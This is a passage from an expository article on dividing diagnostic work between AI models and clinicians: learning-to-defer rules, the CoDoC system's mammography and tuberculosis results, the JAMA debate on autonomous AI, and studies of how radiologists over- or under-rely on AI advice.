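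Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study a model that can hand a case to a second model that takes more computing power, but the mathematics is the same if the second party is a clinician. They show that confidence works as well as the optimal rule if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second party. In the example, the two rankings differ. If the clinician were right on 90% of films in every group, the rankings would match, and group C would be the best group to defer. Confidence fails when the second party is a specialist who does well on only some kinds of case. It also fails when the recorded answers are so unreliable that nobody can do better than chance on some cases, so handing those cases over wastes time.

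Advice could in principle do better than deferral. An advised clinician who adopted the model's answer on every film in groups A and C, and kept her own on every film in group B, would get 926 right, the same as the deferral system. If she could tell which answer to trust on individual films within a group, she would do better still, because a deferral system uses only one answer per film. But in the example she doesn't quite match the model on group A, and its wrong advice on group B lowers her accuracy from 90% to 88%. The argument for deferral therefore depends on how well clinicians use advice in practice. If advice instead raised her accuracy on group B to 95%, she would get 929 right, more than the deferral system.

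The kinds of error also differ. Deferring group B leaves 74 wrong answers, including 54 that the model issued on films no clinician saw. Advice leaves 85, all signed by a clinician. A hospital may find it harder to explain the 54 errors that nobody had a chance to catch, but a radiologist's signature doesn't help a patient whose tumour was missed. Clinicians reading the same 800 films on their own would have made 80 errors.

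### The price of a clinician's time

By total errors alone, the system should defer a film even if the clinician is only slightly more likely to be right. A hospital with few radiologists may want a larger benefit from each reading. Jitkrittum and colleagues include a cost, c, for using the second party, and the rule becomes:

defer if P(clinician is right | x) − P(model is right | x) > c.

In the example, deferring a film from group B raises the chance of a right answer by 0.10, so the number of errors falls by one for every ten of these films that clinicians read. The value of c is in units of errors, so 0.05 means that the hospital would accept one more wrong answer to save 20 readings. At that value, the system still defers group B. If c is 0.15, it defers nothing and the total falls back to 906.

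A hospital can instead cap the number of films that clinicians read. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives a procedure that ranks past cases with known outcomes by how much worse the model did than the person, then defers from the top of the list until it reaches the cap. Cases where the person did no better stay with the model, even if the cap has not been reached. With a cap of 100 films, the hospital would defer half of group B and get 916 right, compared with 901 if clinicians read the 100 films with the lowest confidence instead.

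Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, every cap corresponds to some value of c. A tight cap has the same effect as a high penalty for using radiologists' time. If a hospital enforces the cap day by day, a film that would go to a radiologist on a quiet Monday might stay with the model on a busy Friday. Leitão and colleagues criticise standard methods for ignoring capacity. These methods choose the best decision-maker for each case separately, so they could send every case to the most accurate person in a team.

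The hospital also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. The 0-1 loss treats a missed tumour and a needless follow-up scan as equals, but Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows each mistake to have its own weight. Suppose a film has a 4% chance of showing a tumour, and the hospital considers a missed tumour as bad as ten needless scans. The model answers "normal", which is right 96% of the time and has an average loss of 0.04 × 10 = 0.4. On such films, radiologists miss a quarter of the tumours and raise a false alarm on 5% of the healthy patients. They are right only about 94% of the time, but their average loss is 0.01 × 10 + 0.96 × 0.05, or about 0.15. A system that only counts errors would therefore keep this film, while one that weights them would defer it to a radiologist.

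Engineers set the penalty for a reading and the weights when they train the rejector, ideally on the hospital's instructions, and the cap depends on how many radiologists the hospital employs. When a model only advises, the radiologist makes similar trade-offs each time she decides how long to look at a film, and nobody records them. With a deferral system, the hospital has to put numbers on these trade-offs, so a regulator or a patients' group can ask why it set the penalty for a reading at a twentieth of the penalty for an error.

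### CoDoC

Researchers at Google and several partner institutions applied these ideas to medical images in a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents the system. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in July 2023.

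CoDoC leaves the existing diagnostic model unchanged and trains only a separate rejector, which uses the model's output. Dvijotham and colleagues chose this design because a hospital often cannot retrain a model it has bought, whether because of regulation, the manufacturer's intellectual property or limits on sharing data. They acknowledge that training both parts together might give better results.

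For each past case, the rejector needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the truth, established by a biopsy, for example. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it doesn't need the images and that a few hundred cases are typically enough. Because the rejector decides from the score alone, it can't distinguish between two films with the same score, even if a radiologist would find one much easier.

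During training, the rejector learns how accurate the model and the clinicians were at each score. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight it gives to finding disease relative to avoiding false alarms. CoDoC then defers to clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage. Typically, it accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers the films in between. For example, a film scoring 0.02 might get a "normal" report and one scoring 0.98 a recall for further tests, while a film scoring 0.40 would go to a radiologist.

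The boundaries of that middle band are hard to estimate because screening finds few cancers. For one American dataset, the researchers had only 26 cancers to learn them from. Many boundaries may fit so few cases equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths past results across neighbouring scores before it sets the boundaries. The smoothing made almost no difference on the large datasets but improved results on the small one.

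#### Mammograms

The largest mammography test used records of 25,856 women screened at two centres in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months of the X-ray. Two readers interpret each mammogram in British screening, and a further opinion may settle the result. The table gives sensitivity, the share of cancers found, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

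| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set to avoid false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set to find cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |

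The best result for deferral comes from CoDoC with double reading, set to avoid false alarms. It found at least as many cancers as double reading of every mammogram and would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, so people would have examined about a third of the mammograms. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about a fifth.

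The setting that finds more cancers involves a harder choice. Compared with double reading, it would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues class its specificity as "non-inferior" because they had decided to tolerate a loss of up to five percentage points. A screening programme might well accept 18 more false alarms for each additional cancer found, but it would have to decide that itself.

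Their claim for deferral to a single reader is weaker. They describe this version as more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. At the setting that achieves the 15%, it raised slightly fewer false alarms than double reading but found 64.4% of the cancers instead of 67.6%, or about 13 fewer. A programme that adopted this version would save labour but miss some cancers that double reading would find.

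CoDoC also deferred more films from women over 70, although the rejector had no information about age. The model raised more false alarms than the readers did for this group. CoDoC recovered much of the accuracy the model had lost on these women but did not outperform the readers.

In an American test with a different manufacturer's model, CoDoC cut the number of readings by 53% and recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 exams. It found the same share of cancers as the radiologists, 96.7%, but the test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered that figure by more than three points. The researchers also tested the first model on an American population it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. After they retrained only the rejector on local cases, the combination outperformed both the model and the single readers, with 55% fewer readings. A hospital that buys a model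 developed elsewhere could therefore benefit from adjusting the rejector without changing the model.

#### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The task was to choose who should have a laboratory test for the disease. Five commercial models had scored every X-ray, and a group of three radiologists had read the X-rays independently.

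CoDoC improved on three of the five models, raising specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points at similar sensitivity. This required one radiologist reading for roughly every three or four people. Deferral gave no significant improvement for the other two models, which were the most accurate.

Dvijotham and colleagues then tested whether a better rejector would have helped. They allowed up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral and trained the system on the same cases they used to test it, which normally inflates results. Even so, the combination did little better than either of these two models alone. With a strong enough model, there may be no range of scores in which clinicians are more likely to be right. The optimal rule is then for the system to keep every film, so the reasoning that supports deferral would instead support letting the model work alone.

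All of these results come from old records. When CoDoC deferred a case, the researchers looked up what the clinicians had decided at the time, and when it kept one, they counted the model's answer as final. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical and note that nobody used the system in a real clinic. The method gives a fair estimate if clinicians would read the deferred films exactly as they did in the past, but it can't show whether they would read them differently after a model had removed most of the easy ones. The diagnostic models date from 2022 or earlier, and a newer model would probably defer fewer films, or different ones.

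### When people choose what to delegate

A hospital could also let clinicians choose which cases to give to the model, so that they save time but keep control over the division of work. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, compared the two directions of delegation in experiments on classification tasks, using an AI that was more accurate than the participants. People and the AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI.

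The AI benefited even from participants who performed poorly, according to *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the 2019 working paper on these experiments. This fits the deferral rule, because a person who is worse than the model overall can still be better on a few cases, and the system performs better if it sends her only those.

Fügener and colleagues attribute people's poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people could not judge their own abilities correctly. They rejected distrust of algorithms as the explanation, because participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy they were given. They argue that the lack of metaknowledge, unlike a reluctance to use AI, is unconscious and fundamentally limits how well people can work with algorithms.

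With the 1,000 films, such a misjudgement could make the clinician and model together do worse than either would alone. The clinician might keep the films that feel easy, in group A, and hand the other two groups to the model. She would get 665 right and the model 220, a total of 885. Because she is right on 95% of the films she keeps, she may see no reason to change. To delegate well, she would have to know that the model does better still on group A, and that she is most useful on group B, even though she makes twice as many errors per film there as on group A. A rejector can learn this from both their past results, but a clinician rarely sees such a comparison.

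Fügener and colleagues' experiments used general classification tasks, and radiologists may know their own limits better than the participants did, especially if their department tells them which cancers they have missed. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a hospital could get the benefits of deferral just by letting its clinicians choose which cases to hand over.

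## The case for separate roles and for AI acting alone

Fügener and colleagues found that people are poor at choosing which cases to hand to a model. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, see a similar weakness in radiologists who work with AI advice. They want hospitals to give radiologists and software separate jobs. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further and expect that software will soon do many medical tasks best without a physician.

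### Separate roles for radiologists and software

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Rajpurkar and Topol proposed giving radiologists and AI "complementary yet separate responsibilities in the diagnostic workflow", as quoted by Carey in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. Rajpurkar says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He told Radiology Today that they sometimes follow the software too readily and sometimes dismiss its valid findings.

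The editorial describes three ways to divide the work. In the AI-first model, software does an early part of the work and the radiologist then interprets the images. For the woman with the cough, the software might summarise her medical record and mention last month's pneumonia. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the software then drafts the report and recommends follow-up. In the case-allocation model, the hospital sorts films by how complex and clear they are. Software handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest.

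The AI-first and doctor-first models divide the steps of a case, so a radiologist still works on every film. She can be misled, for example if the summary leaves out the pneumonia and she finds the shadow more suspicious than she should. Preparing a case can also amount to advising on it. RSNA's example of the AI-first model is a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays overnight. If the radiologist sees the result of that review before she reads the film, she again has to weigh a model's answer against her own.

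Case allocation is the model that resembles learning to defer, and Rajpurkar considers it the most promising. In one version, a screening system clears the films it finds normal and sends only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. This fixed triage rule doesn't depend on how well the radiologist would read a given film. If the screening system calls a film normal with a 70% chance of being right, and radiologists are right on 85% of such films, the rule still clears the film, whereas a deferral system that compares the two chances sends it to a radiologist. Deferring the least clear films can also go wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, it lowered the number of right answers.

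A fixed rule has practical advantages, though. Radiologists skip only the films that the software reports as normal, so the only mistake it can make without a radiologist seeing the film is to miss disease. The hospital can look for these mistakes by checking a sample of cleared films. The rule is also easy to explain to patients, and the hospital can apply it without records of how its radiologists read past films. A hospital with those records could use them to write a better rule, which would then differ little from a learned rejector.

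The editorial is a proposal, and Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They don't favour full automation, and Rajpurkar says current evidence doesn't support either that or fully integrated assistance as the best arrangement. He expects the debate to change once AI can competently handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does.

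### The argument for AI alone

Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They were responding in part to Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who predicts in a recent book that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

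Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the answer. According to Medical Economics, Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, which made some of the models in the studies the authors cite. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes Curai as an online company that treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, so Curai itself divides the work between software and physicians. These interests are a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence, though they don't refute the argument.

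The essay covers five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It leaves out physical procedures such as surgery. Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report the main comparisons.

| Task | Study | AI | Physicians |
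|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations: favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases: correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often, at 19% lower cost | Worked without colleagues, books or internet |
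| Treatment | AMIE, 159 simulated consultations: appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | A voice assistant that adjusts insulin for type 2 diabetes: median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Some of these gaps would probably shrink under normal working conditions, since physicians can usually look things up or ask a colleague. Only one of the five comparisons, the insulin trial, measured how treatment affected patients.

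The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On these tasks, AI alone already equals or outperforms physicians alone, and its lead will probably grow.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. So AI alone will soon provide better care on these tasks than physicians, with or without AI.

The authors expect the lead to grow because models are improving while physicians may lose skills that they leave to AI. They cite endoscopists who appear to have become worse at unassisted colonoscopy after working with AI. They say physicians worsen a model's results partly because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even when one knows it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among experts.

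Their conclusion is more cautious than the title. Axios quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

The claim that physicians worsen the results of a model that outperforms them relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics.

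Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value means the combination did worse than whatever they compared it with.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 370 | +0.64 |
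| Combination against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 |

On average, then, AI helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better using either people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. One team in the sample ran the same experiment on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

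These results fit what Emanuel and his co-authors claim, but they vary widely. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, humans and AI together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. The average loss was medium-sized in 2020 and 2021 (−0.56 and −0.47) and absent in 2022 and 2023 (+0.01 and +0.11, neither clearly different from zero). Tasks with images, the closest to radiology, also showed no average loss.

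The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues included are also old, all dating from before July 2023. According to epocrates, a different meta-analysis, of 83 studies, found no clear advantage for AI, but the *JAMA* authors dismissed it because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. People's habits in handling advice may change more slowly than the models do, so the older experiments still have some value, but their results may not hold for a physician working with a current model.

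Their more recent evidence is mixed. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, which is a weaker finding than that physicians make the results worse. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, which appears to describe the same review, reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and that some teams, though fewer than half, beat both clinicians alone and AI alone.

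Much seems to depend on how clinicians and AI work together. In one study the essay cites, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians who used it. The trial by Everett and colleagues also used GPT-4 but had it compare its analysis with the physician's. There the gap was only two to five points.

### Why deferral could still work

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Their average therefore describes AI-assisted decision-making and includes almost no cases in which a system chose who should answer.

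Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. One, by Hemmer and colleagues in 2023, used a form of learning to defer. The model classified images and estimated how a person would classify each one. It kept the images where its own confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the person, and gave the rest to the person. People alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 84%. In another experiment, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. The therapists alone scored 75%, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 93%. In both experiments, the AI did better than people alone, and the combination did better than either.

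The third experiment, on writing summaries, showed no such gain, and the average effect across all three was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiments can't establish that dividing the work usually succeeds, but the first two are counterexamples to a general rule that adding people to an AI that outperforms them makes the results worse.

To see how this is possible, suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 cases and physicians on 850. Fifty of the cases are unusual, and of these the model gets 30 right and physicians 40. If physicians review every answer, correct 20 of the model's errors and wrongly change 40 of its right answers, the total falls to 930. If they instead decide only the 50 unusual cases, it rises to 960. Deferral helps only if physicians do better than the model on the cases the system hands over, and average accuracy over all cases doesn't show whether they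 do. The system also has to identify those cases. If it handed over 50 at random, about five fewer answers would be right than if the model decided every case.

The argument for AI alone therefore depends on what "consistently better" means. Physicians may still have something to add if the AI is better on average, even in study after study. The argument holds if the AI is better on every kind of case that a system can recognise, and the best deferral system would then hand over no cases. Something like this happened in CoDoC's tuberculosis test, where deferring to radiologists brought no significant gain for the two most accurate models.

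The authors' example of chess fits the stricter meaning. Medical Economics recounts that by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has the whole position as input, while a medical model may lack information that a physician could get by examining the patient. The authors also acknowledge that a few studies since 2024 found that physicians matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features. If physicians are better on such cases, and a rejector can recognise them, those are the cases to hand over to physicians.

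The essay's wording is also compatible with this. In the opening that Khosla Ventures has posted online, the objection is to physicians who are in or on the loop "to correct AI errors". In standard learning to defer, a clinician who receives a deferred case never sees the model's answer, so she does not correct it.

### Simulated cases and real patients

The case for AI alone also depends on the assumption that a system that does well in studies will give patients better care. Most of the published replies dispute this. The AMA's John Whyte objected that many of the cited studies were simulations and that some did not support the thesis, according to TecnoAndroid. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it means that much of the evidence is still to come. In a newer result from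 2026, an autonomous system called MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians, but it also worked from simulated health records.

Wachter accepts more of the thesis than Whyte does. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

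Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied on Wachter's site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They argue that the laypeople in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's symptoms and could turn a "worst headache" into a "bad headache", a mistake that a patient talking directly to the AI would not make. They also cite AMIE's success at drawing out information, but AMIE interviewed actors, so its results are weak evidence of how real patients would describe their illness.

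Advocates' best evidence comes from a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made their own, which were worse. This answers the objection that AI succeeds only on prepared cases. However, the study tested an advisory workflow, and the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. It also compared only the quality of recommendations, so it doesn't show which patients recovered better.

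Sumant Ranji, a physician at UCSF, explains why that matters in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Decades of research on health care quality have shown that improving a measurable step, such as following a guideline, does not always improve patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where support from a language model improved clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Emanuel and his co-authors could respond that the clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial tested clinicians working with AI, not AI alone. But the case for AI alone assumes that better-looking decisions make patients healthier, and the trial still undermines that assumption.

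Wachter's other objection is that physicians do much more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to doormen, whom people expected automatic doors to replace. Doormen also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doormen don't cause deaths, whereas American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Wachter's point is a good reason to keep physicians in medicine but a weaker one for giving them the final say on every question, because a physician can break bad news or help a patient choose between treatments without having the power to overrule a model's diagnosis.

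Vinay Prasad, one of the physicians who replied, wrote that AI alone could well turn out better than a doctor with AI, and was surprised that anyone would deny the possibility. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published three months before the essay, accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. It also notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI, and calls for studies in live clinical settings.

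The most important qualification for the woman's X-ray is that the *JAMA* paper, according to epocrates, makes an exception for radiology. It argues that people and AI work best together there because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. This is consistent with the paper's wider argument, which applies only where AI is clearly ahead, but it conflicts with Rajpurkar's view that the assistive model often underperforms in radiology. An exception for a whole specialty is also rather coarse. A hospital would have to compare its own model with its own radiologists on each kind of film, because a model that reliably recognises tuberculosis may still miss a faint shadow behind a collarbone.

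## Whether clinicians use the final say well

Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles and the case for AI alone both assume that clinicians handle advice badly. A clinician with the final say can accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance). If she approves whatever the software finds, she has only formal authority and the software has the real authority. She has real authority if she often overrules it, but patients benefit only when she is right to do so.

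### Alerts for blood clots in the lung

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to show what radiologists do with AI advice when a patient's care depends on it. The study covers 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of a large academic health system. Doctors had ordered the scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, the sites introduced an AI tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading list and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise it shows a grey marker. In both cases, a radiologist reads the scan and signs the report.

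About 54,000 of the scans date from before the tool arrived, so the findings on agreement come from the other 63,000. Radiologists confirmed 84% of the clots that the AI flagged and agreed with 97% of its negative results. For every 1,000 scans, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI flags nothing | 16 | 878 |

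By these counts, agreement with negative results is 98%; the 97% seems to be an average over radiologists.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, but the difference in agreement rates could arise simply because clots are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and a radiologist and an AI read the scans without seeing each other's answers. Each finds 95% of the clots and wrongly reports one in 1.5% of the other patients. The radiologist would then agree with 83% of the AI's positive results and 98% of its negative ones. The real radiologists agreed with the AI about as often, so the agreement rates can't show whether its advice changed anyone's mind. They also overruled about as many positive results as negative ones.

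In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have begun to check its alerts less carefully. Hospitals also have reasons to encourage agreement, since a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart because they had no independent record of which patients had a clot. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.1% of scans before the tool was introduced and 10.3% with it, so either the AI changed few diagnoses or the changes cancelled out.

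Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the alerts. Five years after the rollout began, some still rejected half of them, while the median radiologist rejected none. The median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and would have seen about seven alerts in a year. At an average rejection rate of 12%, a year without a rejection would be quite common, so it is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Female radiologists confirmed 88% of the AI's positive results and male radiologists 82%, and experience made no clear difference.

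Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that radiologists will defer more to the AI when they are overloaded or in a hurry. Radiologists rejected 15% of alerts on night shifts and 18% on day shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. The shift is only a crude measure of workload, though.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the picture that had triggered an alert. Those who did so for about 8% of alerts confirmed 81% of the AI's positive results, compared with 91% for those who did so for about a quarter of alerts and 81% for those who did so for nearly half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who looked least relied on their own reading, while those who looked most were checking the AI's evidence and finding reasons to reject its results. If so, a hospital can't judge how well a radiologist supervises the software by counting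 how often she overrules it.

Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the second scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, but treatment may also have dissolved the clot. Even when both had found a clot in the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of second scans. Where the radiologist had rejected an alert, both found a clot in 31% of second scans. The radiologist may have missed some of these clots, but others may have formed later, and there were probably only a few dozen such patients.

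Mortality stayed about the same after the rollout, while the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to reading 10.4. The tool did not necessarily cause either result. Staffing may have changed, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the tool's causal effects in later work.

### How an ideal reader would use the AI's score

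To judge whether radiologists use advice well, researchers need readings of the same kind of case with and without advice, and a reference answer for each case. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected both for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019 that uses only the image. Most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the reference answer, and "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

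The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions did influence them, narrowing the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy by 4%, which supports the professional bodies' argument that clinicians can use information the model lacks.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this puzzle by comparing the radiologists with an ideal reader, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a patient has a disease divided by the probability that he doesn't:

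odds after advice = odds before advice × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of an AI score is how many times more common that score is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 40% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.67, and the AI gives a score with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with hers, the odds rise to 0.67 × 3 = 2, a probability of 67%.

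Real readers may give too much or too little weight to either source. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this with two weights, b for the AI's evidence and d for the reader's own:

log(odds after advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before advice).

An ideal reader has b = d = 1, but in the version that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would go from 40% to only 48%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

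Automation neglect makes advice less useful, but it wouldn't normally make it harmful. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, will change fewer decisions than she should, though an ideal reader would also have changed the ones she does. In the experiment, however, the AI's advice made radiologists less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

This seems to be because they treated the AI's score as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist were looking at the same film. An ideal reader asks what the score adds to what she has already seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a score of 0.30. Taken alone, this score multiplies the odds of disease by about 3.9. But the radiologist has seen a marked shadow and already puts the probability at 60%. Among films that look this suspicious, the AI usually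 gives a much higher score if the disease is present, so a score near 0.30 is, say, only half as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The score should therefore lower her estimate to 43%. If she ignores the overlap and uses the multiplier of 3.9, she raises her estimate to 67%, even with the low weight of 0.26.

The radiologists' answers followed this pattern. For AI scores between 0.2 and 0.6, seeing the score raised their average estimates, whereas it would have lowered an ideal reader's. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

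Agarwal and colleagues also tested other explanations, including fear of liability and lack of effort. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that the patient was healthy, whereas fear of liability might have made them willing only to raise estimates. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause either. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, and radiologists took 4% longer with the AI's advice than without it. Athey, Bryan and Gans argue for giving people the final say because it makes them work harder, but harder work would not by itself correct a mistake about how two pieces of evidence overlap.

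Agarwal and colleagues used the same data to calculate which cases a hospital should give to a radiologist alone, to the AI alone, or to a radiologist with AI advice. They found that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI advice, but that many more should if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own. The result therefore supports separate roles only while radiologists make these mistakes, and some make them less than others. In the study, 48% of the radiologists did better with advice than without it. The AI was also old. A newer model might give fewer uncertain predictions, but its evidence will still overlap with the radiologist's as long as both read the same film.

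Underreliance also appeared in a smaller experiment that had biopsy results for every test case. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The radiologists did better with AI advice than without it but worse than the AI alone, mostly because they rejected correct advice. Before a second round at least a month later, each radiologist was shown their own accuracy with and without AI advice, and the AI's accuracy. In that round, they saw the AI's prediction at the start of each case, without first giving their own diagnosis. They followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

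### When the advice is wrong

Other studies find that clinicians trust AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 points, even though they had training in AI literacy.

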